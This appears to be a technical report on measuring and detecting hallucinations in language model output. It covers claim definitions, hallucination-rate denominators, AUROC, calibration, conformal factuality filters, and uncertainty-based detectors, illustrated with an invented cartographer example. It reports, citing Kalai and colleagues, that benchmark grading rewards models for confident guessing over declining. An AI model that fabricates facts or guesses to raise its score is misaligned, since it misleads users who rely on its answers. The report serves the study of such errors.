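# Scoring factual claims for hallucination risk: what a few test questions can show and what needs a larger evaluation

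## Factual claims, fabrication and risk scores

A hallucination is false or made-up content that a language model states as fact. It usually reads as plausibly as the true sentences around it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles with three different years, all wrong. A hallucination detector gives each factual claim in a model's output a number, called a risk score, which should be higher when the claim is unsupported or made up. To test whether a detector does this, evaluators first have to define what a claim is and what it means for one to lack support.

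In an invented example, someone asks a chatbot about Tilda Varnholm, an obscure Swedish cartographer, and it replies: "Tilda Varnholm was a cartographer born in Luleå. She received the Halvard Medal in 1934 and later taught at a school in Piteå." The only available evidence is a short entry in a regional encyclopedia, which lists her as a cartographer born in Umeå in 1891 and doesn't mention awards or teaching.

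A claim is one statement that a reader can check as true or false by itself. The answer contains four.

| Claim | Against the encyclopedia entry | Against the world |
|---|---|---|
| She was a cartographer | Supported | True |
| She was born in Luleå | Contradicted | False |
| She received the Halvard Medal in 1934 | Unverifiable | False: there was never such a medal |
| She taught at a school in Piteå | Unverifiable | True: an old staff register lists her |

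Only the person who invented the example can fill in the right-hand column so confidently. A checker with only the entry sees the middle column, where the medal and the teaching post look the same.

### Support, truth and fabrication

A claim is supported if the chosen evidence backs it up and unsupported otherwise. Three of the four claims about Varnholm are unsupported, and two are false. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) distinguish faithfulness, which is agreement with a given source document, from factuality, which is agreement with the world. They note that some researchers treat the source as the fact, in which case the two words mean the same thing.

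Ji and colleagues also divide hallucinations by their relation to the source. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and a model's summary gives 2021. An extrinsic hallucination can be neither confirmed nor refuted from the source, as when the summary adds that China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine and the article doesn't mention them. An extrinsic hallucination may well be true, because the model may have drawn on correct outside knowledge. People who want a summary have little tolerance for additions, even accurate ones, but such additions are more acceptable in open conversation.

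Kalai and colleagues define the same terms differently. They call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the user's prompt and extrinsic if it contradicts the training data or external reality. Varnholm's teaching post is an extrinsic hallucination by the survey's definition, but it is not a hallucination if the word means a plausible falsehood. Two studies that define the word differently can therefore report very different hallucination rates for the same text, even if both counts are correct.

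SciHal 2025, a competition in detecting hallucinated claims in the answers of AI research assistants, used labels that distinguish unsupported claims from false ones. *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection* (Schopf, Vladika and colleagues, 2025) reports that each competing system receives a claim with a reference and labels the claim as entailment (the reference supports it), contradiction or unverifiable. A finer version of the task has eight labels, which separate unverifiable claims related to the reference from unrelated ones and add categories such as numeric error, entity error and opposite meaning. Under the three-label scheme, Varnholm's occupation is an entailment, her birthplace is a contradiction, and the medal and the teaching post are both unverifiable. A detector that flags everything except entailments will therefore flag the teaching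 post, which is correct if the standard is faithfulness but wrong if it is factuality.

Contradictory and unverifiable claims are harder to tell apart in practice than the label definitions suggest. Schopf and colleagues found that when claims contained information absent from the reference, annotators had labelled some as contradictions and others as unverifiable, with nearly identical justifications. The SciHal test set exaggerates the problem, however, because its organisers filled it with claims on which a human expert and a language model had disagreed.

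Fabrication is narrower than either lack of support or falsehood. A fabricated claim is an unsupported claim whose content the model made up, such as a nonexistent court case, a citation to an article nobody wrote, or the Halvard Medal. The wrong birthplace could instead be a copied mistake, if an old obituary in the training data said Varnholm was born in Luleå. Kalai and colleagues discuss copied mistakes, and also errors that come from a model being bad at a task. For example, when asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and correctly answered 1. It is seldom clear from an answer's text which kind of error it contains, but repeating the question sometimes helps. When asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to respond only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates, whereas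 a copied mistake would probably stay more or less the same.

Kalai and colleagues explain fabrication with ordinary statistics. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to reproduce the distribution of a large body of text. Anyone could also use such a model to sort valid statements from invalid ones, by checking whether it gives each statement a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues use this to show that, apart from some correction terms, the rate at which the model generates errors is at least twice its error rate at sorting. Some facts can't be sorted reliably by any method. For example, nothing in a person's name predicts their birthday, so a model has no pattern to fall back on when the training text offers too little information. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20%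 of birthdays. The result applies to models whose probabilities fit their training text, as pretraining tends to make them, but not to a model that always replies "I don't know".

Later training could in principle teach a model to decline, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the grading used in most benchmarks rewards guessing instead. Under right-or-wrong grading, a guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05, while "I don't know" scores 0. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. They propose that the instructions state a confidence threshold *t* and that a wrong answer lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so that guessing is worthwhile only above that confidence. A penalty of 1 point corresponds to a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 9 points to 90%. The paper proves a theorem about pretraining in an idealised setting, but its claim about grading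 rests on a plausible argument from incentives, with no experiment in which changing the grading reduces fabrication.

### Units of scoring

A detector can score a whole answer, a sentence, a claim, an entity (a name, date or place) or a token (a fragment of text that a model processes as one piece). The choice of unit changes the count. The Varnholm text counts as one hallucination out of one when scored as a whole answer, and as two out of two when scored by sentence, because both sentences contain a falsehood. Scoring by claim gives two false claims out of four, which shows that half of the answer was correct.

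Entities are even more precise, since a flag on "Luleå" shows exactly which word to check. But an error may not be in a name. If the answer had denied that Varnholm ever taught, no entity in it would be wrong. Tokens are the natural unit for methods that use a model's own token probabilities. But a token is often only part of a word (Kalai and colleagues give the example of "DEEPSEEK" split into D, EEP, SEE, K), and part of a word is neither true nor false. Someone therefore has to choose a rule for combining token scores into a score for something people can check.

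Scoring each answer as a whole works well when the answer is a single date or name, but it is crude for longer texts such as biographies. Kalai and colleagues count any response with at least one falsehood as an error, though they say that degrees of hallucination would be more natural for such texts.

Splitting claims into smaller units does not automatically improve detection. When Schopf and colleagues instructed DeepSeek-R1 to break each SciHal claim into subclaims, judge these one by one and combine the verdicts, its weighted F1 fell from 0.49 to 0.44. Weighted F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of each label's cases a system finds with how often it is right when it uses that label. The model rejected whole claims over a single unsupported detail, while the annotators seemed to have judged claims by their overall meaning.

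### Hallucination rates and their denominators

Even with whole answers as the unit, a "hallucination rate" depends on the denominator. An example is AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced the test, with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Models get no search tools and are told to answer only if confident. A grading model marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model is not certain without a table counts as not attempted.

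The page for the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the rate as follows:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The denominator excludes correct answers, so the formula measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it fails to produce the right one. A model that got 99 questions out of 100 right and the last one wrong would therefore have a hallucination rate of 100%, while a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

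Such a figure is a share of the questions the model did not get right, but it is easy to misread as a share of all answers. One news article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks to harder business*, describes the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, yet reports both 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Those cannot both be shares of the same total. The model did not get 46% of the questions right, and 88% of that 46% is about 40% of all questions.

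The effect on a comparison between models can be large. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives results for two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. These figures give three different error rates.

| Wrong answers as a share of | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
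|---|---|---|
| all questions | 26% | 75% |
| attempted answers | 54% | 76% |
| non-correct responses | 33% | 99% |

The newer model does better in every row, but its lead is about 22 percentage points among attempted answers and about 65 among non-correct responses. On AA-Omniscience, a lead in hallucination rate can disappear almost entirely when only attempted answers are counted. Jackson and colleagues report a hallucination rate of 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 81% for GPT-5 (high), with accuracies of 16% and 39%. These figures imply that roughly half of the answers each model attempted were wrong. Haiku declined far more often, which is valuable to a user who can look up the answer elsewhere. A user who reads only the answers Haiku gives has little reason to trust them more than GPT-5's.

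The benchmark's main measure, now called the net score, is 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions. A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, so guessing raises the expected score when a model is more than 50% confident, though the original instructions to the models did not include that threshold. In the first results, from November 2025, the best model scored 4.8 and only three were above zero. On the October 2026 version, Gemini 4 Carbon (High) leads with 54 and has a hallucination rate of 11%. Those two figures imply that it answered about 59% of all questions correctly and about 5% wrongly.

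The two versions use different questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 questions in the new set and warns against comparing the two directly. But the company removed questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on the new set than on the old, so easier questions do not explain the rise.

### Risk scores and probes

All of these rates describe a model's performance on a set of questions. From them, a user can estimate roughly how many answers will be wrong, but not which ones. For that, the user needs a risk score for each claim or answer. For example, a detector might give 0.9 to the claim about the Halvard Medal and 0.1 to the claim about Varnholm's occupation. The 0.9 means a 90% chance that the claim is false only if the detector's scores are calibrated. AUROC separately measures how well the scores rank hallucinated claims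 above supported ones.

How often a model hallucinates and how well a detector finds the hallucinations are separate questions, and answering one may not help answer the other. Suppose a model produces 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false. A detector that gives every claim a score of 0.5 finds none of the 50 and a perfect detector finds them all, but the model's hallucination rate is 5% either way.

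Schopf and colleagues' best SciHal entry, a combination of three small fine-tuned models, won the three-label task with a weighted F1 of 0.60. This score measures how well the system sorted claims. It doesn't show how often research assistants hallucinate, because the organisers had used a language model to alter 75% of the claims to get enough errors of each type.

The word "probe" can blur the same distinction. It may mean a test question used to see whether a model fabricates, like the one Kalai and colleagues asked about the dissertation title. In many machine-learning papers, a "linear probe" is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states, for instance to predict whether a statement is true. This classifier is itself a detector, whereas a test question produces output on which a detector can be tried. From here on, this report uses "probe" only for the test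 question and calls the classifier an "activation classifier".

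## How a risk score is judged: ranking, thresholds and calibration

Suppose an evaluator puts ten probes to a chatbot, takes one claim from each answer and runs a detector on it. A careful check then shows that the chatbot made up five of the claims and that good evidence supports the other five. These are the detector's scores, which are as invented as Tilda Varnholm:

| Claims | Risk scores |
|---|---|
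| Fabricated | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 |
| Supported | 0.65, 0.4, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 |

The fabricated claims mostly score higher. The fabricated claim that scores 0.3 might cite a made-up article in a real journal, and the true claim that scores 0.65 might give an obscure date of birth. Ten claims are enough to show how each measure works, but far too few to establish how good a detector is.

A detector's risk scores can be good enough for one use and useless for another. An editor might check the riskiest claims first, a company might block every claim above a certain score, and an app might show its users the score as a percentage.

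### Ranking claims for review

The editor needs only the order of the claims, and AUROC measures how well the scores rank fabricated claims above supported ones. It is the fraction of pairs, each with one fabricated and one supported claim, in which the fabricated claim has the higher score. A tie would count as half a pair. Five fabricated and five supported claims make 25 pairs. The fabricated claims at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 each outscore all five supported claims, which gives 15 pairs. The one at 0.6 outscores four and the one at 0.3 outscores three, so the AUROC is 22/25 = 0.88.

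AUROC summarises the whole ranking, but an editor may only have time to check the claims at the top. In the example, the first three checks all find fabrications, and it takes seven checks to find all five. Another detector would also get 22 pairs right if its only mistake were to rank one supported claim above three of the fabricated ones. One of the editor's first three checks would then go to a supported claim, but six checks would be enough to find every fabrication. Which detector is better depends on how many claims the editor can check.

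### Flagging claims at a threshold

A company that blocks claims has to pick a threshold. At 0.5, the detector flags five claims, of which four are fabricated and one is supported. Recall is therefore 4 of 5, because one fabrication gets through. The false-alarm rate is 1 of 5, because the detector flags one of the five supported claims. Precision is 4 of 5, because four of the five flags are correct. Other thresholds give other results:

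| Flag claims scoring above | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 7 |
| 0.5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.68 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 3 |

Plotting recall against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve (AUROC) is again 0.88. Precision also depends on the mix of claims, and would be lower in text where fewer than half the claims are fabricated.

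A high AUROC doesn't guarantee good results at the threshold someone needs. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2026) compares several detectors on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. One detector, lexical similarity, measures how much wording a model's repeated answers to a question have in common. For the model Mistral-7B, it had an AUROC of about 0.86, but its recall was 0% at a false-alarm rate of 10%. Roughly a tenth or more of the harmless questions must have received risk scores at least as high as the riskiest hallucinated one. The ranking could still help an editor with plenty of time, but not a company that can tolerate only 10% false alarms.

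### Telling a user a probability

An app that shows users "70% likely to be made up" needs calibrated scores. About 70% of the claims that score 0.7 should be made up, and likewise for every other score.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each claim's risk score and its outcome, which is 1 for a fabricated claim and 0 for a supported one. The fabricated claim at 0.9 contributes (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, the fabricated claim at 0.3 contributes 0.49, and the supported claim at 0.65 contributes 0.4225. All ten contributions add up to 1.445, so the Brier score is 0.1445. A perfect detector would get 0, and one that gave every claim 0.5 would get 0.25. A poor Brier score can come from bad calibration, bad separation between fabricated and supported claims, or both.

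Expected calibration error (ECE) looks at calibration alone. It sorts the claims into bins by score and compares, within each bin, the average score with the share of claims that are fabricated:

ECE = sum over bins of (claims in bin / all claims) × |share fabricated − average score|

With two bins, split at 0.5, the lower bin has an average score of 0.23 and one fabrication in five claims, a gap of 0.03. The upper bin has an average score of 0.73 and four fabrications in five claims, a gap of 0.07. Each bin holds half of the claims, so the ECE is 0.05.

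That low ECE depends on the number of bins. For the same scores, it is 0.14 with five equal bins and 0.26 with ten. Most of the ten bins contain at most one claim. The share of fabrications in a one-claim bin can only be 0 or 1, so any score in the middle looks badly wrong. More data reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), the ECE of GPT-5.2's stated confidence on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 and 20 bins. The model mostly reported a few values such as 95 and 100, so a small change in the bin edges moved many answers into different bins. Some researchers also report a version without bins, such as the smoothed ECE in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026), which averages over nearby scores.

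Calibration can get worse while ranking stays the same. Squaring all ten scores, for example, turns 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.3 into 0.09 but keeps the claims in the same order, so the AUROC stays at 0.88. The average score, however, falls from 0.48 to 0.30, although half of the claims are fabricated. The two-bin ECE rises from 0.05 to about 0.20 and the Brier score from 0.1445 to about 0.187. The threshold of 0.5 now flags only two claims, and the company would have to lower it to 0.25 to flag the same five as before. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives another example, in which a model inflates all its confidence values by an equal amount and keeps its AUROC.

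A detector can also be perfectly calibrated but unable to rank claims, for example if it gives all ten claims a score of 0.5 when half of them are fabricated. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this case, with an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5, as a reason to report both measures. Bad calibration is usually easier to fix than bad ranking. With enough labelled claims, an evaluator can work out how often claims with each score are fabricated and convert the scores accordingly, but a conversion that preserves the order of the scores can't improve the ranking.

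### Setting a threshold from held-out data

A threshold of 0.5 has no special significance. An alternative is to decide which error rate is tolerable and then find the threshold from labelled data. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) do this in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* for a system that answers a question if the risk score is at or below the threshold and abstains otherwise. On a held-out set of labelled answers, they choose the largest threshold that keeps the hallucination rate among the answered questions at or below the target, so that the system answers as many questions as the target allows.

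In the ten-claim example, a target of 20% gives a threshold of 0.4. Five claims score 0.4 or less, and one of them is fabricated, which is exactly 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.6 would add a second fabrication and increase the rate to 33%, and the rate stays above 20% at every higher threshold. A target of 10% requires a threshold below 0.3, which leaves only three claims. Coverage, the share of questions the system answers, is therefore 50% with the 20% target and 30% with the 10% target.

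The hallucination rate on the held-out set is only an estimate, and the rate on new questions may be higher. Phillips and colleagues measured the difference by setting thresholds for target rates between 5% and 30% and averaging the distance between each target and the actual rate on separate test questions. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of short-answer questions. When risk scores for Ministral 8B on biomedical questions relied only on the model's uncertainty, the hallucination rate stayed well above strict targets. A model's confident errors get the same low risk scores as its correct answers, so lowering the threshold doesn't remove them.

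Combining the uncertainty scores with an activation classifier trained on right and wrong answers brought the rates closer to the targets in most settings. Phillips and colleagues conclude that a strong AUROC does not show that a system can work reliably at a strict error rate. They tested small models and short answers, so the failure may look different in larger models or longer texts.

### Tests with a guaranteed false-alarm rate

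A threshold that worked on held-out data isn't guaranteed to work on new cases. A hypothesis test can at least guarantee a limit on the rate of false alarms. It flags a case only when the case's risk score would be surprisingly high if there were no hallucination.

Li and colleagues build a test like this for whole prompts. They collect *n* calibration prompts that the model answers without hallucinating and compute a risk score for each. A prompt qualifies if at least 18 of 20 sampled answers overlap enough in wording with the reference answer. For a new prompt, they compute a p-value:

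p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (*n* + 1)

The detector flags the prompt if p is no larger than the tolerated false-alarm rate. Suppose the new prompt is harmless, like the calibration prompts, and comes from the same source. Its score is equally likely to take any rank among the *n* + 1 scores. The chance that it ranks first is 1/(*n* + 1), the chance that it ranks first or second is 2/(*n* + 1), and so on. Such a prompt therefore gets a p-value of 5% or less at most 5% of the time.

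The same formula sets a minimum size for the calibration set. The numerator is always at least 1, so p can never be smaller than 1/(*n* + 1). If the five supported claims from the example are the calibration set, a new claim with a score of 0.99 outscores all of them but still has a p-value of 1/6, or about 17%, so a detector with a 10% limit on false alarms could never flag anything. For a 1% limit, 1/(*n* + 1) has to be at most 0.01, so *n* has to be at least 99. With a smaller calibration set, the detector can guarantee the 1% limit only by flagging nothing.

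Even 99 items is a bare minimum, because the detector then flags a new case only if its score is higher than all of theirs. The 1% limit also applies only to the average over all the calibration sets that the evaluator might have drawn, and a particular set may happen to contain no high scores. If the scores have no ties, the chance that the real false-alarm rate exceeds 1% is 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37%. Li and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee, that the limit holds with high probability for the calibration set actually in use, but this takes more data, and their default is 1,000 prompts.

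They also combine several risk scores and correct for the extra chance of a false alarm that each additional score brings. With five scores and a 1% limit on false alarms, the corrected detector needs at least 228 calibration prompts to flag anything. With 228, it can flag a prompt only if each of its five scores is higher than the same score for every calibration prompt. At a looser limit, with a false-alarm rate of 10%, the combination had a recall of about 76% on the HaluEval benchmark with Llama-2-13B, compared with about 72% for the best single score.

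None of this guarantees recall, because the calibration set contains no hallucinations. A detector that assigned scores at random could also keep false alarms within a 10% limit, but it would catch only about 10% of hallucinations. The p-value describes how often harmless cases score this high, so a p-value of 0.01 doesn't mean that a claim has a 1% chance of being true. Calculating the probability that a claim is fabricated would also require knowing how often fabricated cases score this high and how common they are.

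Other tests need stronger assumptions. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) compare a model's uncertainty at each token with the uncertainty in answers without hallucinations. They prove that their test's error rates shrink exponentially as answers get longer, but the proof assumes that the uncertainty values within an answer are independent. They acknowledge that the values are not strictly independent and defend the assumption as an approximation.

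### Conformal factuality

Limiting false alarms protects true claims from being flagged, but a reader may care more about whether the remaining claims are true. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced a filter that splits an answer into claims, scores them, deletes the riskiest and merges the rest into a new answer. The user chooses an error rate α, and the filter guarantees a probability of at least 1 − α that the new answer contains no false claim.

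Mohri and Hashimoto set the cutoff for deletion using *n* calibration answers whose claims people have checked. For each answer, they find the most lenient cutoff that removes every false claim. In terms of risk scores, this is the lowest score of any false claim in the answer. They sort these *n* cutoffs from most lenient to strictest and use the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

The ten claims can serve as ten calibration answers of one claim each. The five supported claims need no cutoff, and the fabricated ones need cutoffs of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3. For an error rate of 20%, the filter uses the cutoff at position 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, rounded up to 9, when the ten are ordered from least to most strict. The ninth cutoff is 0.6, so the filter keeps only claims that score below 0.6. A new answer is equally likely to take any of the 11 places in this order, and the filter fails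 only if the answer needs a stricter cutoff than the ninth, so the probability of failure is 2/11, or about 18%. With ten answers, the method can't guarantee an error rate below 1/11, for the same reason that p-values have a minimum.

This reasoning requires the calibration answers and the new answer to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order wouldn't change their joint probabilities. Questions drawn at random from a single pool meet this condition. The guarantee holds even if the risk scores are bad, but the filter then has to delete much more.

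Mohri and Hashimoto tested the filter on GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets. They labelled the claims themselves because they had found many errors in earlier crowd-sourced labels. Before filtering, about a quarter of the biographies were free of false claims. The filter raised this to about 80% but removed around half of the claims. On questions that people typed into Google, it raised the share of correct answers by about 15 percentage points and removed about a quarter of the claims.

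The guarantee does not cover how much of an answer remains after filtering. An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. In the ten-claim example, the filter empties five answers and leaves a fabrication in one, for a success rate of 90%. But a reader sees only the five answers that still contain a claim, and one of those is wrong. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, therefore propose reporting the share of answers that are not empty and the success rate among those answers.

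Even when some text remains, filtering can delete most of an answer's claims. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, applied a 90% guarantee to medical answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo. With one of Mohri and Hashimoto's scoring methods, an average of 24% of the claims remained. A better combination of scores raised this to 39%. They also developed a version that lowers the guarantee for difficult questions to keep more text. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required deleting almost everything, while a 63% guarantee kept nearly the whole answer.

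The guarantee also holds only on average across questions. Cherian and colleagues tested the original method on thousands of short biographies and found that its error rate was higher for people whose Wikipedia pages were viewed less often. A user who asks mostly about obscure people like Tilda Varnholm could see an error rate far above the stated one. No method can give an exact guarantee for every individual question without strong assumptions, but Cherian and colleagues show how to get one for each of several groups of questions chosen in advance.

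Like the 1% false-alarm rate, the guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 questions in half, calibrated on one half and tested on the other, the success rate had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Some of that variation must come from the small test halves, but a company that calibrates a filter once and keeps the cutoff may still end up noticeably above or below its target.

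If the new questions or answers differ from the calibration data, the guarantee no longer applies. When Chen and colleagues calibrated the filter on labelled claims from GPT-4 and used it on answers from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the success rate could fall below the target, especially on mathematics problems. In another experiment, they replaced some of the true claims in the test answers with convincing false ones, and the success rate dropped sharply as the share of false claims grew. Adding enough similar falsehoods to the calibration data brought the success rate back to the target, but the filter then removed every claim from far more answers. The risk scores couldn't separate the convincing falsehoods from true claims, so the filter had to delete both.

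## Risk scores taken from the model itself

A threshold or a conformal filter can only be as good as the risk scores it uses. Many detectors compute these scores without outside evidence, using the model's stated confidence, the probabilities it assigned to its words, a comparison of several of its answers, or its internal states.

These methods need different kinds of access. Some use only the text of the answers, so they work with any chatbot. Others need token probabilities, which not every provider supplies, or internal states, which outsiders can usually read only if the model's weights are public. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, put 16 detectors into one benchmark and timed them on a small model, Llama-3.2-3B:

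| Method | Access needed | Extra text per answer | Time for 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | One very short reply | 11 s |
| Self-evaluation | Text, ideally token probabilities | One longer reply | 174 s |
| Token probability | Token probabilities | None | 5 s |
| Agreement between answers | Text | Five more answers | about 440 s |
| Semantic entropy | Text, ideally token probabilities | Five more answers | 444 s |
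| Activation classifier | Internal states | None | 5 s |

Generating the extra answers takes almost all of the time in the slowest methods. The activation classifier is fast, but someone first has to collect labelled examples to train it.

### Stated confidence and self-evaluation

In the simplest method, the detector shows the model the question and the model's own answer, and asks for a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. The risk score is 1 − *c*, so a claim about the Halvard Medal with a confidence of 0.9 gets a risk score of 0.1.

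A model's stated confidence is a poor measure of hallucination risk. On Llama-3.2-3B, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.58 across OpenHalDet's datasets, while three methods that compare repeated answers reached 0.68 or 0.69. Models such as GPT-5.2 also tend to repeat a few confidence values, so many claims get tied scores.

Self-evaluation asks the model whether its answer is correct and uses the probability behind the verdict:

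risk = 1 − P("correct")

Suppose the model gives "correct" a probability of 0.7 and "incorrect" a probability of 0.3. It will probably reply "correct", but the risk score is 0.3, compared with 0 for an answer where "correct" has a probability of 1. Without access to token probabilities, the detector has only the verdict to use, so it must score every answer as 0 or 1.

Self-evaluation works better on short answers than on long ones. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) asked two Llama models whether particular sentences in their own responses contained hallucinations. The AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.89 for trivia answers but only between 0.58 and 0.68 for sentences from long responses. Fine-tuning the models to answer this question helped only a little.

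### Token probability and entropy

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. Suppose that after "Tilda Varnholm was born in", a model gives Luleå a probability of 0.4 and Umeå and Piteå 0.3 each (treating each name as one token). It picks Luleå. The perplexity of a token is 1 divided by its probability, which is 2.5 here. It would be only 1.02 if the model had given Luleå a probability of 0.98. For an answer of *T* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_T, the formula is:

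perplexity = exp(−(log *p*₁ + … + log *p*_T) / *T*)

Entropy takes into account all the tokens that the model could have picked:

entropy = −sum over tokens of *p* × log *p*

The entropy over the three towns is 1.09, using natural logarithms. If the model gave Luleå a probability of 0.98 and Umeå 0.02, the entropy would be about 0.10. Both scores take almost no extra computation, because the model already computes these probabilities.

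Averaging token probabilities over a long answer can hide a single guess. If 19 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.1, the perplexity is still only 1.13. Obeso and colleagues therefore score a name or date by its most uncertain token. Even this score can reflect uncertainty about wording or topic rather than facts. For example, the model may split its probability between "cartographer" and "mapmaker", or between describing Varnholm's education and describing her maps.

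How informative these probabilities are also depends on the model. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) compared the length-adjusted probability of generated biographies with how factual they were. The correlation was 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.47 for GPT-4o, but close to zero for two Gemini models.

### Agreement between repeated answers

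Another way to measure uncertainty is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. As Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) state in *FactSelfCheck*, this approach assumes that true information stays largely the same from one answer to the next while made-up content varies. A model that knows Varnholm's birthplace should keep naming the same town.

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, is the best-known detector of this type. One version uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. In OpenHalDet, this version works as follows:

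1. The chatbot generates five more answers to the same question.
2. The detector splits the original answer into sentences.
3. For each sentence and each new answer, the NLI model estimates the probability that the answer contradicts the sentence.
4. The average of the five probabilities is the sentence's risk score.
5. The highest sentence score becomes the score of the whole answer.

For the sentence "She was born in Luleå", the five probabilities might be 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives a risk score of 0.56.

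A made-up detail may not be contradicted by anything, however. If the other five answers never mention the Halvard Medal, the NLI model finds no contradiction and the risk score stays low. FactSelfCheck can count missing support instead. It uses a language model to turn the original answer into facts with three parts, such as (Tilda Varnholm, received, Halvard Medal), and then looks for the same facts in the other answers:

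risk = 1 − (answers that contain the fact / all extra answers)

If only one of five answers mentions the medal, the medal claim gets a risk score of 0.8. But a true, minor detail, such as Varnholm's teaching post, may also appear in only one answer and get the same score. Exact matching can also miss a fact that another answer words differently, so Sawczyn and colleagues tested versions in which a language model judges whether each answer supports the fact. All versions need more language model calls than those used to generate the answers.

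Bouchard and colleagues compared the two rules on ten combinations of model and dataset. In all ten, scoring a claim by how strongly the other answers support it worked better than scoring it by how little they contradict it. One likely reason is that the other answers more often omit a fabricated detail than contradict it.

Scoring individual facts also helps with corrections. Sawczyn and colleagues gave a language model the facts flagged by their detector, FactSelfCheck, and asked it to correct the text. This increased the factual content by 35.5% over a baseline, compared with 10.6% when they gave the model whole sentences flagged by SelfCheckGPT. FactSelfCheck detected hallucinated sentences about as well as the leading methods that compare repeated answers.

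### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how widely repeated answers spread across different meanings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023. Suppose a chatbot answers ten times where Varnholm was born. Six answers say Luleå in various wordings, three say Umeå and one says Piteå. A language model or NLI model puts two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other, which gives clusters of 6, 3 and 1. Their shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy of these shares is:

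−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

The score would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning, and ln 10 (about 2.30) if each had a different meaning. Without the clustering step, ten different wordings of "Luleå" would also get 2.30.

The 0.90 is a score for the question, so it is the same whether the user sees "Luleå" or "Umeå". A score based on how often each answer appears would be 0.4 for Luleå and 0.7 for Umeå. But this would give the higher risk to Umeå, the correct answer according to the encyclopedia.

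Results for semantic entropy depend heavily on the implementation. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, its AUROC was 0.91 in Obeso and colleagues' tests but 0.71 in OpenHalDet. The two studies report similar AUROCs for perplexity (0.90 and 0.91) and for a simple activation classifier (0.92 in both), so the choice of model and dataset can't explain the gap. Obeso and colleagues sampled ten answers, clustered them with GPT-4.1 and counted each equally, while OpenHalDet sampled five, clustered them with a much smaller NLI model and weighted each by its probability. The two studies also selected their questions differently.

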